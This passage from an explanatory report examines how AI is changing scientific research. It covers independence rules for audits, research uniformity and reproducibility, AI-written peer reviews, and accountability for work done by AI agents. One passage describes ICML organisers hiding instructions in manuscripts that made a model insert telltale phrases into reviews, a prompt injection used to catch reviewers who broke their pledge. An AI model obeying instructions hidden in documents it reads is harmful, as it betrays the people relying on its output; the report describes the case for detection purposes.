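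The developer hires and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, reports that the payment can't depend on the audit's result and that the two can't have any other financial ties. These rules prevent the most obvious conflict of interest, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to please the developer.

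The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. Wilson Sonsini notes, however, that the developer can impose security and confidentiality rules. The lead auditor must sign the report, so a named person is accountable for it.

The developer publishes the auditor's findings. Latham & Watkins says the developer has 30 days to post a summary and a redacted report and to send redacted copies to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. No state body has an explicit right to the full version, according to DLA Piper (2026).

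The audit also has a limited purpose. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as a check on whether the developer has complied with the Act and has adequate internal controls for doing so. The Act covers some risks of using AI inside a company. Cooley (2026) explains that developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. But an auditor could confirm that a company had done these assessments without testing whether its research findings were correct or its automation index was accurate.

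Illinois could make the audits more independent by choosing the auditors itself and paying them with fees charged to developers. The auditor could also decide what to redact, after giving the developer a fixed period to identify trade secrets and security risks.

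## Studies of the literature: is research becoming more uniform, and is checking keeping up?

Company reports cover a few large laboratories. Researchers study how AI is changing research as a whole by analysing thousands or millions of publications. These studies don't assign scientists to use AI or not, so differences between users and non-users may have other causes.

### The range of topics

The largest of these studies, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model classified 310,957 of them (0.75%) as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts. Its labels agreed well with those of human experts (an F1 score of 0.875). Most of the period came before large language models, so the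 results mainly concern older kinds of machine learning.

To measure range, the team used a second model that turns each title and abstract into 768 numbers. These act as coordinates, and papers on similar subjects get similar ones. For each discipline, the team drew 1,000 AI papers at random, calculated their average position c, and measured how far the most distant paper was from it:

knowledge extent = the largest value of ‖pᵢ − c‖

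where pᵢ is the position of paper i. If the papers were towns on a map, this would be the distance from their average position to the remotest town. The team did the same with 1,000 papers that didn't use AI, and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times.

The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and it was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The AI papers were also more concentrated around a few problems. Popularity, earlier citations and funding hardly explained which topics attracted AI, but the availability of data did. This is a plausible mechanism, since machine learning needs data.

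The 4.63% figure is a difference between two groups of papers, one of them very small. It doesn't show that science as a whole covers less ground than before, although the paper's abstract describes AI adoption as shrinking "the collective volume of scientific topics studied". Part of the difference may also come from vocabulary, because two abstracts that mention neural networks may get similar coordinates even if one is about tumours and the other about glaciers. Papers that share any tool, such as an electron microscope, might cover less ground than all other papers, so comparing AI papers with such groups would show how much of the narrowing is specific to AI.

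Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing an AI paper spread 3.46% more widely around it than papers citing one without AI, which counts against a simple story of narrowing. However, the papers citing AI research cite one another less. If ten papers cite the same work, there are 45 possible citations among them, and the share of these that exist was 22% lower for AI research. If nine of the 45 existed in ordinary research, about seven would exist in AI research.

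The team takes this as a sign that scientists are working on the same popular problems without building on one another's results. This would waste effort, but it could also help with checking if somebody notices the overlap and compares the results, because two teams that unknowingly do the same study are more independent than colleagues who share methods and data. Hao and colleagues accept that a narrower focus may help replication.

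Individual scientists have good reasons to use AI anyway. Those who used it published 3.02 times as many papers a year and received 4.84 times as many citations. But the career analysis classed anyone with at least one AI paper as an AI user, and productive scientists have more chances to publish one. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 20% chance of having at least one AI paper, compared with 7% for a scientist with ten. The advantage remained when the team compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes it less likely that this selection effect explains the whole gap. The team still says it can't fully establish that AI caused the advantage.

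### Whether uniformity makes findings less reliable

Research on a narrow range of topics can still be correct. A 2019 study by Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans addressed reliability more directly. They compared published claims about how drugs change gene activity with results from a separate programme of automated experiments on cultured cells. For about 2,500 claims with at least two published findings, they also examined the community of researchers behind each claim. Claims from centralised communities, in which the same authors contributed to many of the papers and used similar methods, replicated less often than claims from separate teams with different methods.

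This supports the theory that Duede and Evans later set out, but other explanations are possible. A new subject may have only a few connected teams and many uncertain claims simply because it is new. A claim may also be true in one kind of tissue but not in the cells used to test it. James Evans is an author of this study, the theoretical paper and the study by Hao and colleagues, so the three are not fully independent.

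In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn of "monocultures of knowing", in which questions and methods that suit AI displace the others. Researchers may then believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those AI can test. A monoculture can also affect whose viewpoint counts if scientists treat a model as neutral even though its training data and its developers' choices have shaped it.

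They describe a risk but don't measure how common it is. Hao and colleagues' measure isn't a direct test of it either, because scientists could study as many topics as ever while using the same few methods. The experiment in which Claude agents made a narrower range of analytic choices than human teams is more relevant, though it covers only one dataset.

Some evidence suggests that AI is not making research more uniform. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., *Science*, 2025) found that people who reached research through an AI search tool read newer work and more books than users of ordinary search. In an experiment described in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, 936 AI agents produced 936 studies over 12 weeks. In a blind comparison with recent human preprints, the agents covered a similar range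 of topics, but only 20% of their studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers.

The range of topics may be similar partly because people chose the agents' broad themes. Without human direction, the agents clustered around small open-weight models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. The gap in new concepts is large, but human authors have more reason to present their work as new, and a rater who sees only the text can't easily tell whether an idea is new or just presented that way. Together, the two results suggest that counting topics can miss a loss of variety.

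### More papers, and reviews that AI may have written

The five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026). Reviewers also have to read the submissions that are rejected. If all five conferences had accepted 32% of submissions in 2024, as ICLR did in 2025, they would have received about 37,600, though some of these would be papers that another conference had already rejected.

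Most of this growth happened before researchers had capable language models, so AI tools can't be its main cause. Kusumegi and colleagues tried to isolate the tools' effect by examining about two million preprints posted on three servers between 2018 and mid-2024. They inferred from the wording of abstracts which authors had started to use a language model. These authors then posted about a third more papers on the server for physics, mathematics and computer science, and over half more on the servers for biology and social science.

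The timing makes this better evidence than a simple comparison of users and non-users, but it isn't proof. Authors are counted as users once they post a paper with the telltale wording, and they may have adopted the tool because they already had several papers to write. The study also found that complex, polished prose had become a poor sign of quality in papers written with AI. Reviewers who relied on good writing to sort submissions quickly have therefore lost that shortcut just as submissions are increasing. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist and journalist Tim Requarth quotes a comparison of such acceleration to adding lanes to a road when the delay is at the tollbooth.

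Some reviewers seem to use AI to keep up. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI had written about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026. The company benefits from publicity about AI-written text, and its estimate depends on how often the software wrongly flags human writing. If the software catches every AI-written review but also flags 1% of human reviews, the true share is about 20%. If it flags 10% of human reviews, the true share is about 12%. Running the software on reviews from before ChatGPT's release is a good way to measure this error rate, because nearly every flag on them must be a false alarm. Reviews by non-native speakers who used AI only to correct their English are harder to classify.

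The estimate is therefore good evidence that the practice is common, but weaker evidence for the exact percentage. It also can't show whether the reviewer or the model judged the paper, since one reviewer may read a submission carefully and ask a model to write up the notes, while another may paste in the whole paper and submit whatever comes back.

If the 21% estimate is right and AI-written reviews are spread at random across papers, about a fifth of papers with four reviews have at least two written by AI. If models also made the judgments in those reviews, an error the models share could easily look like agreement between two reviewers.

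### Better documentation and the estimate of reproducibility

Documentation has improved. Coakley and colleagues used language models to search 56,800 papers from the five conferences for seven items that help others repeat an experiment, such as the code, the data and the hardware. They checked the method against papers that people had labelled. Among the 52,328 papers that reported empirical work, the share with at least five of these items rose from 8% in 2014 to 43% in 2024.

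They did not rerun any of the experiments. To estimate how many papers were reproducible, they took success rates from an earlier study and multiplied them by the share of papers with each kind of material:

| Material | Papers in 2014 | Papers in 2024 | Assumed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and open data | 11% | 64% | 86% |
| Open data only | 57% | 27% | 33% |
| No open data | 32% | 9% | Not estimated |
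| **Estimated as reproducible** | **28%** | **64%** | |

The 2024 estimate is 0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33%, or about 64%. Papers without open data add nothing to the total.

The success rates come from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen and colleagues, 2025) and rest on very few papers. The 86% is six out of seven papers, and the 33% is five out of fifteen. If one more of the seven had failed, the estimate for 2024 would drop from 64% to about 55%. The 86% also includes papers that were only partly reproduced. The papers tested date from 2012 to 2016, when few researchers shared code and those who did may have been unusually careful. Now that most authors share code, its average quality may be lower. Coakley and colleagues call the estimate highly uncertain.

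The figures also depend on what counts as sharing. The newer study counts a paper as sharing code if it mentions a link, whether or not the link works. For the earlier *State of the Art*, Gundersen and Kjensmo reviewed 400 papers by hand and checked the links. Only 6% of those papers shared code, according to MIT Technology Review's *Researchers are struggling to replicate AI studies* (2018), compared with 13% for 2014 in the newer study, though the two samples also cover different conferences and years.

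A paper counts as having open data if it uses a well-known public dataset. The rise in open data from 68% to 91% makes results easier to reproduce, but it may also mean that more researchers test their methods on the same benchmarks, so any faults in those benchmarks would affect more results. The study doesn't report how many different datasets the papers used.

Even if the estimates are right, the number of papers that nobody could reproduce grew between 2014 and 2024, because their share halved while the field's output increased tenfold. Applying the percentages to the number of empirical papers gives about 780 papers outside the reproducible group in 2014 and more than 4,000 in 2024.

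Four of the five conferences introduced reproducibility checklists during this period, and the fifth introduced an optional statement. Coakley and colleagues compared the yearly improvement before and after these changes for each of seven items at each conference. Improvement was faster afterwards in only 15 of the 35 cases, about as many as would be expected by chance. Hardware reporting was the exception, especially at NeurIPS. This test could easily miss a real effect, because ICML had only two years of data after its checklist, and open data was already so common that it could hardly rise faster. But most of the improvement began before the checklists, so they can't have caused it.

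Other fields also show that a written policy doesn't guarantee sharing. *Science* requires authors to share data, but 69% of its 2,680 papers from 2021 to 2024 did so, according to Infobae's *Expert analyses how AI will allow scientists to "do more"* (2026). In medicine, only about 12.5% of nearly 4,000 studies of models that predict patients' health reported sharing their code, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *MIT: Only one in eight medical studies makes its code available*. Some journals with low rates had policies that encouraged code sharing.

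### When AI does the checking

Direct tests gave less favourable results than the 64% estimate. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that SAI Labs had AI agents test claims from papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026. The agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight of 92 papers with at least five testable claims. Some of the failures may be due to mistakes by the agents, so the true reproduction rate could be much higher.

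The same article describes a Stanford-led study in which an AI tool found an average of 3.8 objective errors per NeurIPS paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. Errors can increase even as documentation improves, since an author can share code that contains a mistake. Longer papers have room for more errors, and the tool's own mistakes may affect the two years differently. People would need to check a sample of the tool's findings from each year before attributing the increase to AI.

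AI tools can also catch errors before publication. In a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to ICML 2026, 35% said that a Google tool had found errors in their manuscripts, and 31% said that its comments had led them to run more experiments. The political scientist Roger Pielke argues in *The Coming Replication Revolution* that AI has made independent checks so much less work that a skilled researcher can now rebuild many analyses from the published paper and data.

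Sharing code helps only if somebody examines it, and *How AI could slow scientific progress* points out that peer reviewers rarely do. Cheap AI checks could fill this gap, but they also produce accusations that somebody has to assess. Pielke describes an anonymous AI-assisted audit of 138 papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. The audit appeared six days before a vote on a wealth tax in California. It listed 147 serious problems, but 94 of these were contested choices rather than defects, and by its own account none overturned a core result. Zucman called it an "AI hit job". The audit is public, but its code and data are not, so readers can't trace how the auditor reached each finding. They also don't know who would have to correct a finding that turned out to be wrong.

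## Who answers for a result: rules, arguments and surveys

Unlike the anonymous audit of Saez and Zucman, scientific papers carry their authors' names, so readers know who has to answer for them. When AI agents do the research, a name may no longer be enough to identify who is responsible, because the person who signs the paper may not have made the decisions in it or even know about them.

### One faulty paper and the people around it

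Accountability covers explaining a result, correcting it, bearing the consequences if it is wrong, and receiving the credit if it is right. These usually go together, but an AI research agent can separate them. Suppose a doctoral student has an agent analyse the survey of pupils. The agent accidentally includes sixty pupils twice and reports that an extra hour of sleep goes with five more points in mathematics. The head of the laboratory adds her name to the paper, a journal publishes it, and a school starts its first lesson later. A year later, a reader notices the duplicates.

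The student can use the trace to find the step where the agent combined two overlapping files, but he can't explain why the model overlooked the problem. The model's developer is better able to investigate that, but owes the journal's readers no explanation. The authors can ask for a correction, but only the journal can publish one or retract the paper. If the university investigates, the student probably has more to lose than the head of the laboratory, who has a permanent post. She may also have received most of the credit, such as a grant, and the developer may have advertised the study as a success for its model.

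The team behind The AI Scientist-v2 could explain and withdraw the faulty paper its system produced. But most people who use AI research agents don't work for the company that made the model. A rule that holds authors responsible determines who bears the consequences of an error, but it doesn't give those authors the means to explain the error.

### What journals, servers and conferences require

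The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has for years required every author to agree to answer for all aspects of the work. An AI system can't meaningfully make such an agreement. In January 2026, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations, with separate parts for authors, reviewers and editors. According to the blog Journal Metrics, the section bars AI tools from authorship and requires authors to disclose their use of AI when they submit a paper.

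Other organisations already had similar rules. The journals *Nature* and *Science*, the preprint server arXiv, and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, all adopted theirs in 2023. ICLR introduced its rules for the 2026 conference.

| Organisation | Can AI be an author? | What authors must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | No | Use of AI, at submission |
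| COPE | No | Which tool they used, and how |
| *Nature* | No | Use of a language model, except for copy-editing |
| *Science* | No | Use of AI, with the prompts and the version of the tool |
| arXiv | No | Significant use, following the customs of the field |
| ICLR | No | Any use of a language model |

COPE and ICMJE can only advise. A journal can reject or retract a paper and inform the author's employer, and ICLR can reject a submission that breaks its rules without sending it for review. In March 2026, ICML applied a similar penalty to some reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. The organisers hid instructions in the manuscripts that caused a model to insert certain phrases into a review, then rejected about 500 papers submitted by reviewers whose reviews contained those phrases. Undisclosed use of an agent for analysis is harder to detect, because a table of results looks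 the same whether a person or an agent produced it.

The publisher Frontiers gives authors more detailed advice in its guide *Be transparent*, which tells them to document which decisions were theirs and to correct any error AI introduced, with an erratum or retraction if necessary. It also suggests a check for each type of output. For a statistical claim, authors should rerun the calculation in code and compare it with the raw data, which could expose the duplicated pupils if they also counted the records. For an interpretation, they should have the model generate it two or three times to see whether it stays the same, then look for objections. Generating it again adds little, since a model tends to repeat its own errors.

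### How many researchers use AI, and how many say so

Surveys suggest that more than half of researchers now use AI in some form. In *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (2026), da Silva, Du and Eyal collect results from several of them:

| Survey | Respondents | Share using AI | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiley, 2025 | Not given | 62%, up from 45% in 2024 | 64% worry about invented content, up from 51% |
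| Elsevier, 2025 | 3,000 | 58% | 27% feel adequately trained |
| US academic scientists, 2025 | 232 | 65% | 78% worry about misinformation |

The overview gives no response rates for the two publishers' surveys. The American survey seems to appear twice, and the other entry puts the sample at about 777 people, which would mean a response rate of 30%. People who use AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. If nonrespondents were half as likely as respondents to use it, the true share would be about 42% instead of 65%. These surveys also count a scientist who uses a chatbot to polish a paragraph or prepare a lecture the same as one who lets an agent run a whole study.

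Most researchers seem to approve of disclosing the use of AI. Da Silva and colleagues cite a *Nature* survey of more than 5,000 academics that found strong support for requiring disclosure. But few papers include it. In a preprint from December 2025, Yongyuan He and Yi Bu searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 of them, or 0.1%, disclosed the use of AI. Many of the papers involved no AI, so the rate among those that did must be higher. If a fifth of the papers involved AI, about one in 200 of those disclosed it. He and Bu also found that the use of AI in writing grew about as fast in journals with an AI policy as in journals without one.

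Part of the difficulty is that authors don't know which uses of AI to disclose. The publishers' association STM proposed a classification of AI uses in September 2025 and is now consulting on a common standard for disclosure, according to Knowledgespeak's *Global Reporting Standard for AI disclosure in research consultation opens*. A shared form would make disclosures easier to compare, but it wouldn't help readers much if authors only had to tick a box marked "data analysis". The student in the example could tick that box truthfully without knowing about the duplicates.

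### The responsibility gap

If an agent makes a harmful mistake in a study, it may be hard to find anyone who deserves the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias, writing about learning machines in 2004, called this a responsibility gap. He assumed that people are responsible only for what they could foresee or control. Neither the user nor the manufacturer of a learning machine can foresee everything it will do, because its behaviour depends on what it has learned. The machine can't feel guilt or suffer punishment. So even when nobody has been careless, a machine may do harm for which nobody is responsible.

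An essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal, applies this argument to research. According to the Hastings Center's summary, *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags*, the essay warns that nobody may be clearly responsible when biased or invented results cause harm, particularly in medicine. It also warns that scientists who automate routine work may lose essential skills. That loss would widen the gap in responsibility, because a researcher who has never cleaned a dataset is less likely to notice when an agent does it badly.

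It proposes that institutions may need specialists who validate AI-assisted work, and that some decisions, such as funding awards and publication approvals, may need strict limits on automation. Both measures would put a person at a definite point in the process, but the specialist could also make accountability less clear. If a validator approves the survey paper without noticing the duplicates, the student can blame the validator, who can reply that the student ran the analysis.

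Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, gives a more traditional answer. Agents can't be authors, because nobody can hold them morally responsible for what they contribute, and they shouldn't be called scientists either. The people who use them have three duties:

- to oversee and manage the agents carefully;
- to disclose accurately what the agents contributed;
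- to answer questions and concerns about the research, from other scientists and from the public.

The two positions differ over what a person has to control to be responsible. Matthias focuses on the moment of the error, when the user had no control, but the user did control the earlier decision to rely on the agent. A chemist who publishes measurements from an instrument she never calibrated is responsible for the false readings, although she couldn't have predicted any of them. In the same way, a researcher who publishes an agent's work without testing the agent is blameworthy. This closes much of the responsibility gap when the user was careless. It doesn't settle who is responsible when a user tested the agent properly and was unlucky, but that also happens in research without AI, where journals correct the paper without punishing anyone.

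### Signing more than one can read

Pennock's duties are harder to meet when one person is responsible for many papers. David Yanagizawa-Drott, an economist at the University of Zurich, runs a programme called Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE), in which AI agents write papers on the effects of government policies. *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*, an *Economist* article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that he and a colleague had an AI verifier check 1,000 of these papers. The verifier found errors in all of them and at least one severe error in 842. Some of the 842 may be false alarms, since the verifier can make mistakes.

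Suppose a researcher published 1,000 such papers under her own name. If it took ten hours to read a paper and examine its code, checking them all would take more than five years of full-time work. In one year she could read about 180. If she signed the other 820 unread, about 690 of them would contain a severe error at the rate APE's verifier found. She could still disclose that agents wrote them and promise to answer questions, so she would meet the second duty and appear to meet the third. But she would read each of those 820 papers for the first time only after somebody complained about it.

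She could instead read a random sample. If 30 papers chosen at random had no severe error, she could be 95% confident that the severe error rate in the whole batch was below about 10%. That would be useful evidence about the agents, but up to about a hundred of the 1,000 papers could still be wrong, and she wouldn't know which. She could answer only for the process that produced the papers, and readers should know that.

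Heads of large laboratories already sign papers that they haven't checked in every detail, and so do physicists on some particle physics papers with thousands of authors. They rely on colleagues who did the work and can explain it. When an AI agent did the work, there may be no such colleague. Having another AI system do all the reading doesn't solve this. The same article describes an experiment by Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University on papers in economic theory, in which AI made it easier to check a suspected flaw but didn't reliably replace the human judgment needed to find one.

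The duty of oversight therefore has to limit how many papers a person signs, at least when others will rely on each paper's claims. Pennock leaves the obligation to monitor, audit and evaluate agents as a topic for future research, but a person who runs many agents has to settle what oversight requires before they can carry it out. A journal could ask every author how many papers they submitted in the past year and how many hours they spent checking this one. The answers wouldn't prove that the check was good, but a researcher who submits 1,000 papers would have trouble giving a believable number of hours.

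### Records in place of reputation

Mo (2026), in *Position*, argues that named authors can no longer carry the main burden of answering for results. Earlier changes in science let strangers trust one another's work, but they all relied on human contributors who could answer questions and face sanctions. These changes included peer review, which *Nature* made compulsory only in 1973, and the contribution statements that came with very long author lists.

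Mo asks why scientists accept human explanations, since people can't fully describe their own reasoning either. The chemist Kekulé, for example, claimed to have discovered the structure of benzene in a dream. Mo uses the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how a scientist arrives at an idea and how the scientist justifies it, and concludes that the dream doesn't matter if the justification is sound. She also thinks people give fairly honest justifications because they would otherwise lose their reputation, institutions can punish misconduct, and colleagues can ask further questions. An AI agent has no reputation or career, and its answers may not reflect how it reached the result. Mo therefore wants to replace social accountability with observable workflows, in which tools automatically record what the agent did, which data support which conclusion, and why each step took place.

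Her estimate of how urgently science needs this is weak. She expects the verification gap to grow by a factor of about 250 to 30,000 in five years, because the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every four to seven months while human checking stays constant. But an agent that can work on longer tasks doesn't necessarily produce proportionally more claims, and some of the added capability can go into checking.

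Her main argument doesn't depend on the estimate. A record can do part of what reputation does, since it lets a reader see how a result came about even if nobody remembers. It deters an agent from cutting corners only if somebody reads it and acts on what they find. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, an auditor with the full trace still missed about a fifth of the failures. Even with a record, people still have to make corrections and face consequences.

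Mo's own proposals accept this. She wants papers to classify what AI contributed, for example as experimental design, code or literature review, and to name the person responsible for verifying each contribution. For the survey of pupils, the list might look like this:

| AI contribution | Responsible person | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| Combining the data files | Doctoral student | Compared the number of records with the number of pupils |
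| Statistical analysis | Statistician | Wrote separate code and compared the results |
| Summary of earlier studies | Head of the laboratory | Read the six studies that the argument depends on |

The last column is an addition to her proposal. Without it, a reader can't tell whether someone checked the work carefully or only signed for it. The check in the first row would probably have caught the duplicates, because the student would have found more records than pupils. The list also shows when one person is named for more work than they could have verified. However, it may push the blame onto junior researchers, who are the most likely to do the checking and the least able to refuse. The head of the laboratory should therefore remain responsible for giving them enough time to do it.

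Because people can't inspect every step, Mo proposes three levels of review. Software would check everything for consistency. People would inspect random samples and anything the software flagged, and would fully review high-stakes claims. An agent could explore freely at first, but would need human approval before testing a hypothesis.

A full trace can run to thousands of entries, and most readers want to know about only a few decisions. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, points out that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped, although AI systems now help decide what to study. He proposes keeping a short record during the work so that others can check those choices.

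An entry for the survey might record that the agent suggested studying sleep, diet or screen time and ranked sleep first because the sleep data were complete, and that the student accepted the first choice without looking at the other two. An ordinary disclosure would leave all of this out, and so would the published paper, because papers rarely report the questions that researchers rejected. Such entries could also help explain Hao and colleagues' finding that AI research gathers around topics with plentiful data.

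Keeping the record during the work matters because people tend to remember their decisions as more deliberate than they were. But people can record only the decisions they notice. The student wouldn't have written that the agent combined two overlapping files, because he didn't know it had. So the record works best alongside the trace, which an auditor can search for choices the researcher missed.

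### When nobody answers for the checker

The same problems arise when AI checks research. Pielke describes a working paper by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard that compares 134 pairs of reviews, one by AI and one by a paid human reviewer. An AI judge preferred the AI review every time, which is weak evidence because the judge may share the AI reviewer's preferences. Former journal editors who didn't know which was which preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 cases. A journal that relies on AI reviews still needs an editor who will answer for their mistakes.

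The audit of Saez and Zucman had no editor and appeared during a campaign over Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of California's billionaires. Zucman supported the tax and had co-authored an estimate that it would raise about $100 billion. KJZZ's *Two economists studied California's billionaire tax. They reached wildly different conclusions* (2026) compares this with an estimate by Joshua Rauh of Stanford and a co-author that the tax would cost the state $39 billion. On 28 October, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) published the audit's main figures on his blog, thanked an anonymous reader for the work and called for a "radical revaluation" of the research.

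According to the website *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra separately audited each paper. A third agent then tried to refute every problem they had found, looked for others and graded what was left. This is more careful than relying on one model, although models from different companies still make many of the same errors.

Some of the audit's findings are specific enough for a reader to test. One concerns Tippet and Zucman's proposal that British households with more than £100 million should pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year, after deducting the income tax they already pay. The paper assumes that this income tax comes to 0.2% of their wealth. According to the audit, a study the paper cites uses 1.2% for fortunes between £100 million and £1 billion. At that rate, a household with £200 million would owe an extra £1.6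 million instead of £3.6 million. EconoTimes' *AI Audit Project Flags 2,035 Issues in Research* (2026) reports that the audit calculates total revenue of £8.01 billion, compared with the paper's £10.41 billion. Tippet and Zucman could settle the matter by defending the lower rate or changing it, regardless of who ran the audit.

The totals are harder to interpret. The audit found 2,035 problems in 138 papers, or about 15 per paper. *The Economist* and the verification firm Refine used several AI models to check 100 randomly chosen papers accepted by leading economics journals in 2026, and flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper. The two checks used different definitions, but the comparison shows that a high count doesn't by itself make a body of work unusual. The audit's figures look worse on serious errors. Refine found a grave error in one paper in ten, while according to the audit's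 website, 69% of papers "have at least one". In context, "one" seems to mean a serious problem, but EconoTimes took it to mean any problem, and there is no named auditor to ask.

The most damaging figure is that 97% of the larger errors with a clear direction overstate the paper's claim (703 against 19). Saez and Zucman may have made choices that favour their conclusions, but the grading could also explain the imbalance. The audit graded each problem by how far it undermines the paper's headline claim. An error that made the claim look too weak would hardly undermine it, so it could easily be graded as minor and left out of the calculation. Auditors could test this by applying the same instructions and grading rules to papers by economists who oppose wealth taxes. If the share were also 97% for those papers, it would be due more to the method, or to economics, than to Saez and Zucman.

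*Proposición 40*, an opinion column in the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, summarises the response. Zucman argued that many of the "errors" were choices of method, and that other economists had discussed the papers and later research had improved on them. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, used AI to argue that the audit was itself biased. The column also says that Cowen asked the AI for the audit, although his post credits the anonymous reader. Because the auditor was not named, the blame went to Cowen, who had publicised the audit.

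Pielke, who supports AI-assisted replication, thinks replicators must accept the same scrutiny they apply to others. EconoTimes notes that the audit's website cites no independent review of the findings as a whole. The authors also had little time to reply, because the vote was six days away. At one hour per problem, they would have needed 2,035 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. Voters rejected the proposition, with 53% against. That result doesn't show whether the audit made a difference, but a correction after the vote could not have affected it.

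There are good reasons to let a critic stay anonymous. A young economist who finds errors in the work of famous colleagues may reasonably fear for her career, and her name doesn't affect whether her calculations are correct. Peer review already offers a suitable model, since the editor knows who the reviewer is but the authors don't. A journal or research institute could publish an anonymous audit in the same way, after confirming the auditor's identity and interests, collecting the code and prompts, and giving the authors time to reply to the most serious findings. It would also have to correct the audit under its own name if one of those findings turned out to be wrong.

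## What the constraints cost in speed, money and distorted effort

AI makes some checks very quick and inexpensive for the person who runs them, but not for everyone else, as the audit of Saez and Zucman showed. Replications, records and reviews also take time and money. How much they slow research depends mainly on which part of a study was already slow.

### A hundred-day study

Suppose a study needs 40 days of analysis and 60 days of laboratory work, one after the other. If an AI research agent makes the analysis 20 times as fast, the analysis takes 2 days and the study takes 62 days instead of 100. The study is only 1.6 times as fast because the laboratory work takes as long as before. Even if the analysis were instant, the study would still take 60 days.

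The laboratory could use some of the time it saves to repeat experiments. The table leaves out the analysis of the repeats because the code for it already exists.

| Policy | Average days per study | Average days of laboratory work |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no repeats | 100 | 60 |
| AI, no repeats | 62 | 60 |
| AI, every experiment repeated afterwards | 122 | 120 |
| AI, one experiment in ten repeated afterwards | 68 | 66 |
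| AI, every experiment repeated in parallel | 62 | 120 |

If the laboratory repeats every experiment afterwards, research becomes slower than it was before AI, but repeating one in ten lets it keep 32 of the 38 days it gained.

Repeating a study in parallel adds no time but requires a second laboratory, which has to start before anyone knows whether the first result is worth repeating. If only a quarter of the results are interesting enough to use, and the laboratory waits and repeats only those, a study on average takes 75 days of laboratory work instead of 120 and finishes in 77 days. The second laboratory also has to use different instruments and materials where it can, or its result won't be an independent check.

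### When checking makes research faster

These figures leave out the time that later researchers lose when they build on a false result. In the earlier example with 1,000 hypotheses, 36% of positive results were false. If a later study takes 62 days and is worthless when its starting point is false, each study that builds on an unchecked result wastes an average of 22 days. A replication saves time overall if

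k × f × d × T > C

where k is the number of later studies that depend on the result, f is the chance that it is false, d is the share of false results the replication catches, T is the length of a later study, and C is the time the replication takes. An independent replication catches 95% of the false results, so a 60-day repeat pays for itself once three studies depend on the result. If the replication shares a flaw that lets half the false results through, it takes six studies. If only 10% of the results are false, it takes eleven even with an independent replication.

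A replication can also fail when the finding is true, which happens for one true finding in five at 80% power. If the laboratory repeats each failed replication once before giving up on the finding, the average time required rises to 88 days, and the number of dependent studies needed rises from three to five.

Quick checks make up for the time they take much sooner. If rerunning the code takes a day and exposes a fatal error in 5% of studies, it saves about three days on average for each later study that depends on the result, so it is worth doing even if there is only one such study.

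Sometimes the loss is money rather than time. In *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) describe the Mars Climate Orbiter, a $125 million spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999 because software read thruster data in the wrong units. A $100,000 check would have been worth buying if it had lowered the chance of such a loss by at least 0.08 percentage points. Kohler and colleagues found that AI research agents also make mistakes with units.

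### What a check costs in different fields

Published figures show how widely the cost of a check varies:

- **A machine-checked proof.** GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to write the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean and verify it, compared with the 88 hours OpenAI's agents took to find it. People still had to read the formal statement.
- **A re-run of code.** An agent reproduced the main result of an economics paper in 14 minutes, while the fastest human team in a comparable project took 40 hours, according to dyb, in *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, a blog post about a working paper with the same title. The human teams took 13 days on average. Gao and Xiao's multiverse analyses, which do much more than rerun the code, had a median cost of $56 per paper.
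- **A repeated laboratory experiment.** The A-Lab's robots attempted 58 compounds in 17 days, so they could repeat the whole series in about the same time. Experiments on people take longer to organise. Brodeur and Barbarioli, in *The Replication Engine*, note that the Many Labs project replicated fewer than 30 psychology studies over several years.
- **A repeated clinical trial.** A trial that follows each patient for two years takes at least two years to repeat, however fast the analysis is. If the original analysis took 40 days, an agent that did it in two would shorten the trial by about 5%, while a repeat would nearly double the total time.

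Researchers can therefore rerun all code and recheck all formal proofs, but they have to choose which trials to repeat. Rerunning code and rechecking proofs also finds fewer kinds of error than repeating a trial. For example, rerunning the code for the survey of pupils would count the same sixty pupils twice again and give the same five points.

### Validation as the new limit

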